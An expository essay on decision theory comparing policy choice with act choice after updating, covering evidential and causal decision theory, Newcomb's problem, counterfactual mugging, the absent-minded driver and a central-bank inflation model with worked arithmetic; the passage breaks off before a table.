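# Choosing a policy in advance: when it is enough, and when a decision needs a causal or logical model

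## Acts, policies and expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it has options, beliefs about the world and preferences about how things turn out. Most work in the field is about which option is best in a single given situation. But an agent can also choose a policy, which is a plan made in advance for what to do in each situation it might meet. Someone who decides on Monday to drive to work on Friday unless the radio reports ice has chosen a policy. Usually she will do the same thing she would have done if she had waited until Friday to decide. In some cases, though, the plan made in advance differs from the choice made on the spot, and philosophers disagree about which of them a rational agent should follow.

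### What an option is worth

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* follows the philosopher James Joyce in describing a decision problem by three lists. The acts are the things the agent can do. The states are ways the world might be that the agent can't control. The outcomes are what the agent gets from a given act in a given state. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

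It is easy to get the weights wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same either way. Suppose a pass is worth 100 to him, studying costs 10, and studying lifts his chance of a pass from 50% to 90%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, against 50 for not studying. The weights have to be the probabilities of the outcomes *if* the agent performs the act in question:

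EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and Σ means the sum of the terms. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a matching rule for setting up the problem, which requires the states to be independent of the acts. Passing and failing break this rule. Most of the disagreement among decision theorists is about what "independent" means in the rule or, almost equivalently, how to read the "if" in the formula.

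### Acts and policies

Agents usually learn something before they act. An agent's observation is what it learns, and its prior is the set of probabilities it had beforehand. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on the observation. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. For an agent that acts many times, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function from the whole history of past acts and observations to the next act.

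The table compares the two ways of deciding. In it, x is the observation, π is a policy, and π(x) is the act that the policy assigns to x.

| | Act choice | Policy choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent compares | single acts | whole policies |
| Which probabilities it uses | the prior, updated on x | the prior |
| What it maximises | Σ P(o if a, given x) × U(o) | Σ P(o if π) × U(o) |
| What it does on observing x | the best a | π(x), for the best π |

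The choice of whether to take an umbrella illustrates both columns. Suppose the prior chance of rain is 30% and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. A walk with the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and a walk without it is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the forecast is for rain, an agent that uses act choice updates its probability of rain from 30% to about 63%. Going without the umbrella is then worth only about 3.7, so the agent takes it. If the forecast is for dry weather, the probability of rain drops to about 10% and going without is worth about 9, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

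An agent that uses policy choice compares policies without updating on the forecast. With two possible forecasts and two acts, there are four policies. Always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, and never taking it has 7. Taking it only when the forecast is rain has 8.64, and taking it only when the forecast is not rain has 6.36. The agent picks the third policy and does what it assigns to today's forecast, so it acts as the first agent did. It could also do this calculation after hearing the forecast, provided that it did not update its probabilities on what it heard.

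Comparing whole policies can take much more work than comparing individual acts. With three acts and twenty possible observations, there are about 3.5 billion policies. Decision theorists have mostly not worried about this because, as Barnett notes, they assume an ideal agent with unlimited computing resources.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, hold that choosing a policy in advance and choosing an act after updating often give the same answer, and that the agent that chooses policies does better where they differ. Their reason is that "update on everything you see, then pick the best act" is itself a policy, so an agent that considers all policies can always choose it, while an agent committed to updating cannot imitate every other policy. The argument is sound if we score agents by expected utility under the prior. It is much less clear whether that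 is still the right score after an observation. This is the central dispute over updateless decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit itself to under its prior.

### Two readings of "if"

If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, the result is evidence that the next toss will also come up heads, but it doesn't cause that outcome. An act can likewise be evidence for an outcome, a cause of it, or both. The two main decision theories differ in which of these relations they count when evaluating an act.

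Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an option by what one should expect on learning that the agent takes it. It reads P(o if a) as the conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an option by what it would bring about. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with an agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. On learning that a sensible person took the $1, one would guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. CDT instead considers what would happen if she took the $1 with everything else as it is, which would leave her $99 poorer than if she took the $100.

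To compute with it one needs a way of writing down what causes what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, which many decision theorists now use, is to draw a graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, and every variable comes with probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The *do*-operator then stands for stepping in from outside. To evaluate do(a), one sets the act to a, rubs out every arrow that points into the act, and lets the change run forward along the arrows that lead out of it. Whatever does not lie downstream of the act keeps its old probability. Everitt and colleagues work with the smallest graph that separates the theories, in which a hidden state s influences both the agent's act and the outcome. There the operator comes to this:

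P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s)

The sum runs over the possible hidden states. EDT's conditional probability is the same sum with P(s | a) in place of P(s), which is the only formal difference between the theories in this setting. An EDT agent therefore treats its act as evidence about the hidden state, while a CDT agent does not. CDT can also be formulated without Pearl's graph. David Lewis, for instance, averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions of CDT give equivalent advice in any case that meets their background assumptions.

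The *do*-operator is one way to interpret counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that such a claim is true when its second half holds in the nearest possible world to ours where its first half holds. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, replaces "nearest" with a procedure. One writes an equation for each variable in terms of its causes, deletes the equation for the variable one wants to change, and puts that variable's new value into all the other equations.

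His running example is the smoking lesion, a genetic defect that inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Deleting the equation for smoking and setting smoking to "no" leaves the lesion in place. In the usual version, smoking itself does no harm, so a CDT agent who likes it will smoke. A simple EDT agent gives it up, because people who abstain are less likely to have the lesion. Most philosophers see this as a mistake, although some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough would smoke after all.

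### Newcomb's problem

To many people, the best-known case in which the theories conflict seems to support the opposite conclusion. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined her and guessed which she would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor then left, and the agent knows that its predictions are 99% accurate.

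| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be equal to money. For EDT the accuracy of the predictor goes straight into the weights:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box, because EDT assigns it a much higher expected utility. CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as a state that the act cannot influence. If p is the probability that the box contains the million, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, and also in each column of the table, so CDT ranks it higher whatever the predictor foresaw.

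The predictor doesn't need to be close to perfect. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the EDT values for any accuracy R: R × $1,000,000 for one box, and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for two. One-boxing has the higher value when R is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Nozick supposed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this, and anyone who accepts the EDT calculation at 99% has no obvious point at which to reject it as accuracy falls.

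The predictor has to be accurate about one-boxers and about two-boxers, not just accurate overall. In a population where 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always guessed "both" would be right 99% of the time, and one-boxing would earn nothing. Neal adds that the agent must not know anything about herself that would make the accuracy figure unreliable in her case. He uses a game-show example from Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor asks one contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty, so the case is no longer Newcomb's problem.

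Fifty-seven years of argument have produced no agreement about Newcomb's problem. One-boxers argue that people who think as they do leave with $1 million, while CDT agents, whose reasoning the predictor can follow, typically leave with $1,000. Joyce's answer, as Barnett reports it, is that this comparison takes the wrong perspective. From the agent's perspective, there is some fixed sum N on the table, and she can have N or N + $1,000. Barnett accepts this answer but still one-boxes, arguing that the agent also knows the prediction reliably tracks her decision, and that a theory of choice should not ignore this knowledge.

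Neal defends CDT. He thinks that a moderately skilled predictor could work from statistics about groups of people, and that against such a predictor one should take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect prediction would need a simulation of the agent's thoughts. If a simulated thinker would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, then the agent cannot tell whether she is the person in the room or the simulation whose choice determines what goes into the box. In that case CDT too recommends taking one box. CDT's advice can therefore change with the agent's beliefs about how the prediction is made, even when the payoffs stay the same.

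Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that the link between act and prediction is not causal at all. They compare the agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, yet someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of what the other shows. They base functional decision theory on this comparison, proposing that an agent should ask what would follow if its decision function gave a certain output everywhere it is computed.

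An agent that reasons this way needs probabilities for mathematical facts. Someone who has not yet added 6288 and 1048 can reasonably be 90% confident that the sum is 7336, even though the rules of arithmetic determine the answer. Doing the addition will change her confidence without her observing anything new in the world. An agent's uncertainty about what its own decision procedure will output can be of this kind, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it. Logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved statements and improve them over time, are one attempt to handle such uncertainty.

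An agent choosing between policies still has to decide what it means for an outcome to follow "if" it adopts a policy. Barnett presents a formula by the philosopher Christopher Meacham that deliberately leaves this link between policy and outcome ambiguous, so that it can be read evidentially or causally. Everitt and colleagues found that when an agent has a series of choices to make, EDT splits into two theories, one that treats only the next act as evidence and one that treats the entire future policy as evidence. And a policy of one-boxing is worth a million only if the predictor's guess is connected to the policy, which an agent choosing between policies needs some reason to believe. When can an agent simply pick the best policy, and what must it model about causes, correlations and its own reasoning to do so?

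## When a plan made in advance and a choice made on the spot agree

In the umbrella example, the agent that updated on the forecast and the agent that chose a policy beforehand did the same thing. Two such agents will agree in any decision problem that meets three conditions, whatever the numbers, and most everyday decisions come close to meeting them.

### The conditions and the proof

Call everything that might follow one particular observation a branch. The conditions are:

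1. *Fixed chances.* Each observation has the same probability whichever policy the agent follows.
2. *Separate branches.* Once an observation has come in, the agent's expected payoff depends only on the act she takes there, and not on what her policy would have had her do after some other observation.
3. *Single visits.* The agent never faces the same decision point twice without noticing.

A clinic that tests people for a disease and decides whom to treat will usually satisfy all three conditions. It would break the first if patients who knew that it treats everyone with a positive result found ways to test positive. An insurer could break the second by reading the clinic's rules and basing its fee for patients who test positive on how the clinic would treat those who test negative. A doctor without records would break the third if she saw the same patient twice and gave him a dose each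 time, thinking it was his first visit.

To see why the conditions are enough, take the expected utility of a policy π and split it up by observation:

EU(π) = Σ P(x if π) × E(U if π, given x)

Here x runs over the possible observations, exactly one of which the agent will make, and the second factor is the expected utility of following π once x has come in. Fixed chances allows us to write the first factor as P(x). Separate branches allows us to write the second as V(x, π(x)), where V(x, a) is the expected utility of act a after updating on x. This leaves:

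EU(π) = Σ P(x) × V(x, π(x))

Each term now depends on only one part of the policy, the act for that observation. Changing the act for x changes only the term for x, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum. Since P(x) is a positive constant multiplying V(x, a), the act that maximizes the term is the one with the highest V(x, a). An agent that updated on x and then picked the best act would choose the same one.

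The need for the single-visits condition is less obvious. If the agent passes through x twice without noticing, a change in her policy changes what she does both times. But when she chooses an act at x, she may assume she is changing only what she does now. She would then value the same act differently when planning in advance than when choosing on the spot.

Conversely, if a policy assigns a worse act to an observation with positive probability, its total is lower than it could have been, so the policy isn't optimal. The best policies are therefore exactly those that pick a best act after every observation that could occur. The two methods may still break ties between acts differently, and the prior gives no reason to prefer one response to another after an observation with probability zero.

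All of this holds whether one reads "if" causally or evidentially, as long as one reads it the same way throughout, including in the conditions. It also doesn't help to decide between the two readings. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. An agent who follows EDT takes one box and an agent who follows CDT takes two, whether they compare acts or policies.

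### A medical test

Suppose 20% of the clinic's patients are sick. Its test detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. Treating a sick patient is worth 100, treating a healthy one is worth −20, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

Out of every 100 patients, 18 are sick and test positive, 2 are sick and test negative, 8 are healthy and test positive, and 72 are healthy and test negative. Treating the positives therefore contributes 0.18 × 100 − 0.08 × 20 = 16.4 to the clinic's expected utility per patient. Treating the negatives contributes 0.02 × 100 − 0.72 × 20 = −12.4. Each of the four possible policies includes one of these contributions, both, or neither:

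| Policy | From positive results | From negative results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if positive | 16.4 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Always treat | 16.4 | −12.4 | 4 |
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat if negative | 0 | −12.4 | −12.4 |

A doctor who waits for the test result and then updates her probabilities makes the same choices. After a positive result, the probability that the patient is sick is 18/26, or about 69%, and treating him is worth about 63.1. After a negative result, the probability is 2/74, or about 3%, and treating him is worth about −17. So she treats the first patient and not the second. Her values differ from those in the table only because the table multiplies each value by the probability of the test result. For example, 26% of patients test positive, and 0.26 × 63.1 is 16.4.

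Without the test, the clinic's best policy is to treat everybody, which scores 4, so the test is worth 12.4 per patient. This is an instance of a theorem due to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who updates on it before acting. It holds here because ignoring the test is one of the policies on the list, so the best policy can't be worse than ignoring it.

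The Ramsey–Good theorem compares updating only with ignoring the information. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* proves the stronger claim that no policy does better than one that picks the best act given each signal. Its setting is biological, with payoffs measured in offspring. An animal looking for food can stay put, climb a tree or flee. There is no predator half the time, a snake a third of the time and a leopard a sixth of the time. Before acting, the animal gets a reliable signal of whether a predator is present, but not of which kind. With three acts and two signals, it has nine policies. If it ignores the signal and always stays put, it averages 5 offspring. If it responds to the danger signal by fleeing, the act with the best worst case, it averages 5.67. If it responds by climbing, the act with the highest expected payoff given that signal, it averages 6.33.

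Animals don't have to calculate anything for this to work. Natural selection can favour a fixed set of responses because it does best on average, and the animal will then behave as if it had updated its beliefs and chosen the best act. (This assumes that selection depends only on the average number of offspring, which is not always true.) Where the conditions hold, one can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether it chose a policy or chose its acts one at a time.

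### How much work it saves

The agreement matters in practice because it lets the agent avoid comparing whole policies. With 10 possible observations and 3 acts, there are 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, policies. Since each observation contributes its own term to the sum, the agent can find the best policy with only 30 evaluations, one for each of the 3 acts under each of the 10 observations. Each additional observation triples the number of policies but adds only 3 evaluations.

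An agent that waits until it has made its observation has even less to compare, because it can ignore the other nine possible observations and consider just 3 acts. So even an agent that cares only about following the best policy has no reason to work out the whole policy in advance, as long as it is confident that the conditions hold. It does need the right probabilities given what it has observed, and finding these can be the hard part.

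### Decision trees

So far the agent has acted only once. Theorists usually represent several decisions in a row as a decision tree, where each branching point is either a choice by the agent or a chance event. Suppose the clinic must first decide whether to order the test, which costs 5.

One way to solve the tree is normal-form analysis, which is the same as policy choice: list every complete plan and pick the best. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, sets it out in four steps: list the strategies, work out the probabilities of the outcomes under each, choose the best set of probabilities, and follow that strategy throughout the tree. The clinic has six strategies. It can skip the test and either treat or not, or it can order the test and follow any of the four policies in the table. The best is to order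 the test and treat if it is positive, which scores 16.4 − 5 = 11.4.

The count of six leaves out instructions that the clinic could never use. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, defines a strategy the same way, covering only the points that the agent's own earlier choices have not ruled out. What he calls a "complete strategy" also specifies what the clinic would do with a positive result even if it never orders the test. There are sixteen complete strategies, and many lead to identical behaviour.

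Extensive-form analysis keeps the tree and works backward from the end. After a positive result, treating is best and is worth about 63.1. After a negative result, not treating is best and is worth 0. Without a test, treating is best and is worth 4. For the first decision, ordering the test is worth 0.26 × 63.1 − 5, or 11.4, and skipping it is worth 4. This gives the same plan and value as before without having to compare six strategies.

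In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman turned this way of working into a general method called dynamic programming. It rests on what he named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision and its outcome, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from that point on. This principle applies the agreement result at each stage.

Two of the conditions need adjusting in a tree. The chance of seeing a positive result depends on whether the clinic orders the test, so fixed chances can't hold for the tree as a whole. Instead, given the acts already taken, the chance of the next observation must not depend on what the policy says about later points or about points off the path. Single visits is too weak, because an agent who never meets the same decision twice can still go wrong by forgetting what she did or learned earlier. Game theorists therefore assume perfect recall, under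 which an agent always remembers her own past acts and the information she had when she took them. Perea traces this condition to Harold Kuhn's work of 1953. Perfect recall also guarantees single visits, since an agent who remembers having acted at a point will notice that she has come back to it.

### Why the agent has to maximise expected utility

The proof assumed that a policy's value is a sum with one term for each observation. This is true of expected utility but not of every rule for choosing under risk. Wakker calls this feature the separability of disjoint events and credits it with making updating simple. It means an agent can forget about events that might have happened but didn't, and still carry out the plan she would have made at the start.

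A simplified version of Wakker's main example shows what happens without it. A coin toss sends a person to one of two rooms. In each room she chooses between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. He scores the plans by rank-dependent utility, a rule that transforms probabilities before averaging, using values that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from people's choices. Taking the $40 in both rooms scores 25.7, gambling in both scores 24.2, and gambling in just one scores 23.9.

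Under expected utility, the mixed plan would have to score halfway between the other two. Here it scores below both, because the only plan that removes all risk gets a large bonus. As a result, what this person should do in the first room depends on what she would have done in the second. She should gamble if she would have gambled there, and take the $40 if she would have taken it there. Yet the coin is fair whatever she plans, and the money in one room doesn't depend on her choice in the other.

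People who choose like this have to give something up. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, makes the same point about people who treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. They must violate either dynamic consistency, which means sticking to the plan one made in advance, or consequentialism, which in this literature means ignoring branches that can no longer happen. Wakker discusses a school, led by Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, that keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. He admits that this is hard to do in practice, since what a person should do now may depend on everything that could have happened to her but didn't.

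Peter Hammond found a converse in 1988. As Wakker puts it, solving decision trees stage by stage essentially implies expected utility, even in decisions with a single stage. So an agent who wants to be able to decide as she goes and still follow her best plan has a reason to maximise expected utility.

### The plan as a reason to update

Economists have also used this agreement to argue for Bayesian updating itself. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as its main justification. Wang (2003) cites a theorem of this kind by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton. It keeps all the axioms Leonard Savage used to derive expected utility except the one that requires an agent to disregard whatever two options have in common. An agent who satisfies the remaining axioms and is dynamically consistent must use Bayesian updating. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*,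 derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms for decisions made after learning something.

According to this kind of argument, the agent should choose by her updated probabilities because doing so carries out the policy that looked best beforehand. If a case doesn't meet the conditions and the best policy requires a different act, the argument gives her no reason to choose by those probabilities. She may still have good reason to update her beliefs. Someone who has seen a coin land heads should believe that it landed heads, but it is a separate question whether she should then choose her acts by that belief alone.

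### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

An updateless agent judges acts by its prior, but it can still respond differently to different observations. Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in August 2009, and that November he discussed how planning in advance relates to choosing on the spot in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit him with identifying conditions under which an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated, and give their own version.

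Their version concerns one act in one branch, whereas the proof above dealt with whole policies. Suppose the agent is considering act a in response to observation x. It can split the act's expected utility into branches, as before. If its choice at x has a negligible effect on how likely each branch is and on how well things go in the *other* branches, then only the term for x differs between acts. The agent will pick the act that is best given x, just as if it had updated. They summarize this by saying that an updateless agent "behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to."

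How small is negligible? If the probabilities of the branches stay fixed, the difference between two acts a and b under the prior is

P(x) × [V(x, a) − V(x, b)] + D

where D is the difference that the choice makes to all the other branches together, weighted by their probabilities. The updateless agent agrees with the one that updates as long as D is too small to reverse the sign of the first part. In the medical example there is plenty of room. Treating a patient who has tested positive is worth 16.4 under the prior, so the treatment would have to do more than 16.4 worth of damage elsewhere before the advice changed.

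When an observation is rare, a much smaller effect on the other branches is enough to make the advance plan and the on-the-spot choice differ. Suppose an observation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and one act is better than another by 100 once the observation has come in. An agent that has updated counts the full advantage of 100. An updateless agent weights that advantage by the prior probability, which reduces it to 0.01, so the agent will reject the act if taking it lowers the value of the other branches by just 0.02.

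## Cases in which the best plan and the best later act differ

Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. When one fails, the act that the best policy assigns to an observation may differ from the act that looks best after updating on that observation. Philosophers, game theorists and economists have found examples of all three failures, and the arithmetic in each is short enough to do in full.

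### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a meeting with Omega, a being that predicts people's decisions and never lies. In a version with smaller sums, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100, provided it has predicted that she would pay the $10 on heads. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed heads. She believes Omega, and she knows that paying will bring her nothing.

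Before the toss, the two policies compare as follows:

Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

After she updates on heads, the tails branch has probability zero. Paying is then worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0, so the best act is to refuse.

Two of the conditions hold, because the coin lands heads half the time whatever her policy is and she faces the decision only once. The separate-branches condition fails, because what she gets on tails depends on what her policy would have had her do on heads. In the formula for comparing two acts under the prior, the branch she is in contributes 0.5 × (−$10), or −$5. The effect on the other branch, D, is 0.5 × $100, or $50. Adding D changes the total from −$5 to $45.

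Nesov's own version uses $100 and $10,000, with tails as the losing side, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. He also rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent didn't know about the deal, so she can't have signed a contract beforehand. She will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect. She also can't appeal to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which other versions of her might be collecting the money, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of those worlds. People who accept the arithmetic still disagree about whether she should pay.

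Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions are right with probability r, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. The paying policy is then worth r × $50 − $5 and the refusing policy is worth (1 − r) × $50, so paying is better when r is above 0.55. With Nesov's larger sums, the threshold is 0.505.

A human could make such a prediction. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a lottery company coming to a man's house, while he is out, with the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. His neighbour buys one for him for $100, and the ticket loses. Should the man pay his neighbour back? Other readers replied that preserving the friendship is reason enough to pay. They also doubted that the neighbour would have kept the prize from someone who wouldn't have paid him back. But if the neighbour would have kept it, and is a fair judge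 of character, then the man is in much the same position as the person Omega asks to pay.

The best policy also depends on whom the agent expected to meet. Another reader proposed a second being, No-mega, which rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the reward is $100, and the agent's prior probability is q of meeting No-mega and 1 − q of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − q) × $45, and a policy of refusing is worth q × $100, so refusing is better when q is above about 0.31. For an agent who has updated on meeting Omega, q makes no difference, because paying loses her $10 whatever q was.

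### The absent-minded driver

The best plan and the best later act can also seem to differ when no predictor is involved. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The highway has two exits that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous area (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he drives past both, he will spend the night in a motel (worth 1). When he comes to an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, and he knows this when he plans in the bar. According to the LessWrong entry *absent minded driver dilemma*, the link between his two decisions comes from his poor memory alone.

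If the driver can't randomise, his only policies are to turn off whenever he sees an exit, which is worth 0, and to keep driving, which is worth 1. So he plans to keep driving. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, since his plan takes him past both. Turning off then gives him an even chance of 0 or 4, which is worth 2, more than the 1 he gets by driving on. But if this reasoning makes him turn off now, it would also have made him turn off at the first exit. He must therefore be at the first exit, where turning off is worth 0, so he should keep driving.

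He can do better if he is able to toss a suitably weighted coin at each exit. Let p be the probability that he continues. He gets home if he continues once and then turns off, and he ends up at the motel if he continues twice, so the policy is worth

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty, however. On 100 trips with this policy, the driver would come to the first exit 100 times and the second about 67 times. When he sees an exit, he therefore gives a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. Now suppose he reconsiders and picks a new p to use from here on. If he is at the first exit, his prospects are 4p − 3p² as before. If he is at the second, they are 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives

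0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

His original plan now looks worth 1.6, while continuing with probability 1/3 looks worth 1.8, so he seems to have a reason to change his mind. But if he had left the bar intending to continue with probability 1/3, the trip would have been worth only 1, compared with 4/3 under his original plan.

He wouldn't be content with 1/3 for long either, because a new rule changes how often he reaches the second exit, which changes his beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that turning off with probability 5/9 is the only rule he would never want to revise in this way. In advance, that rule is worth about 1.19, so it isn't the best plan.

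When the driver calculates that he should deviate, he assumes a new action at both exits but keeps the 0.4 probability of being at the second, which he worked out from his old rule. Piccione and Rubinstein trace the problem to the textbook requirement that states be independent of acts. "I am at the second exit" violates that requirement, because whether he gets there depends on what he does at the first.

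Letting the driver's beliefs change with p still doesn't give the planner's answer. The probability of being at the first exit is then 1/(1 + p), and the quantity to maximise becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at about p = 0.53. A reader's comment on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) explained that the answers differ because a trip past both exits is counted twice but yields only one payoff. The numerator is exactly double the planner's 4p − 3p², because every trip with a nonzero payoff involves a decision at both exits. The denominator is the average number of exits the driver reaches per trip. Dividing by it makes turning off early look better merely because he then makes fewer decisions.

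In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) defend 0.53 for a driver who is uncertain about the time as well as about his destination. They argue that when he sees an exit, he learns that he has not already turned off into the dangerous area. On their account, his best plan and his best later choice differ for the ordinary reason that he has new evidence. But a driver who follows their advice on every trip averages about 1.28, compared with 1.33 for one who sticks to the plan.

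### The reply of Aumann, Hart and Perry

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that planning in the bar and deciding at an exit involve different considerations, but they deny that this creates a paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there, not what he does at the other exit, although he knows that the same reasoning will apply at both. In their words, "coordination can take place only before he starts out".

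So take it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and let him choose only what to do at this one:

Turn off here: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue here: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this holds for every optimal plan, provided the agent sets his beliefs by how often he would be at each point in the long run. They also consider a different rule for his beliefs, which counts each trip once and divides its probability equally between the exits it passes. Under that rule, he believes he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and turning off only 4/3, so he has a reason to abandon the plan.

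The reply explains why a driver with a good plan may keep to it, but not how he can find one. Suppose the payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. A driver who always turns off gets 1. He expects 0 from continuing at this exit if he assumes he will turn off at the next, so he stays with his rule, even though always continuing would get him 2. Dai also observes that with the original payoffs, no rule passes the test if the driver can't randomise, although the planner still has a best policy, to keep driving. Dai suggests that the driver simply recall or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out, without asking how likely he is to be at either one, which is what updateless decision theory amounts to in this problem.

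Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answer Aumann and his colleagues on a different point. They ask why a driver whose reasoning leads him to turn off here should assume that he would do something else at an exit that looks identical. They find it equally plausible that a change of mind now is evidence about what he will do next and that it isn't, and they see nothing in the standard decision-tree model that settles the matter. This is close to the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory. A driver who follows evidential decision theory treats his present choice as evidence about his choice at the other exit, so he changes both together in his calculations, while one who follows causal decision theory counts only what his present choice causes and holds the other choice fixed.

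Another option is to describe the problem so that the best plan and the best later act can't differ. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that a decision tree should never take an agent through the same decision point twice. He replaces the driver with two agents who want the same thing, either of whom may reach the first exit first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has a solution the driver couldn't carry out. If one agent always turns off and the other always continues, they get home whenever the one who continues goes first, for an average payoff of 2.

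The change in the driver's probabilities doesn't by itself make his later choices conflict with his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger with the same poor memory, in a car that turns off at each exit with probability 1/2, whatever he does. At the start of the trip and again at each exit, he can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, he puts the probability of winning at 1/4, so a ticket loses him $5 on average. At an exit, he puts it at 1/3, so a ticket gains him about $3.33 on average. He has learned nothing in between, because he always knew he would come to an exit.

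But his best plan is to refuse at the start and buy at every exit, which gains him $5 per trip on average. Buying is also the best act when he gets to an exit. Here it is right to count a trip twice if it passes both exits, because he buys two tickets on it.

### Inflation and the central bank

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government that always does what is best from that point on can end up worse off than one that binds itself to a rule. In 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon applied this argument to inflation in a simple model.

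Their central bank dislikes inflation, but it likes to surprise people with it. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Let i be the inflation rate in per cent, and let e be the rate the public expected. The bank wants to keep its loss as low as possible, and with convenient numbers the loss is

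L = i² − 6 × (i − e)

The table gives this loss for two levels of inflation and two expectations. A negative loss is a gain.

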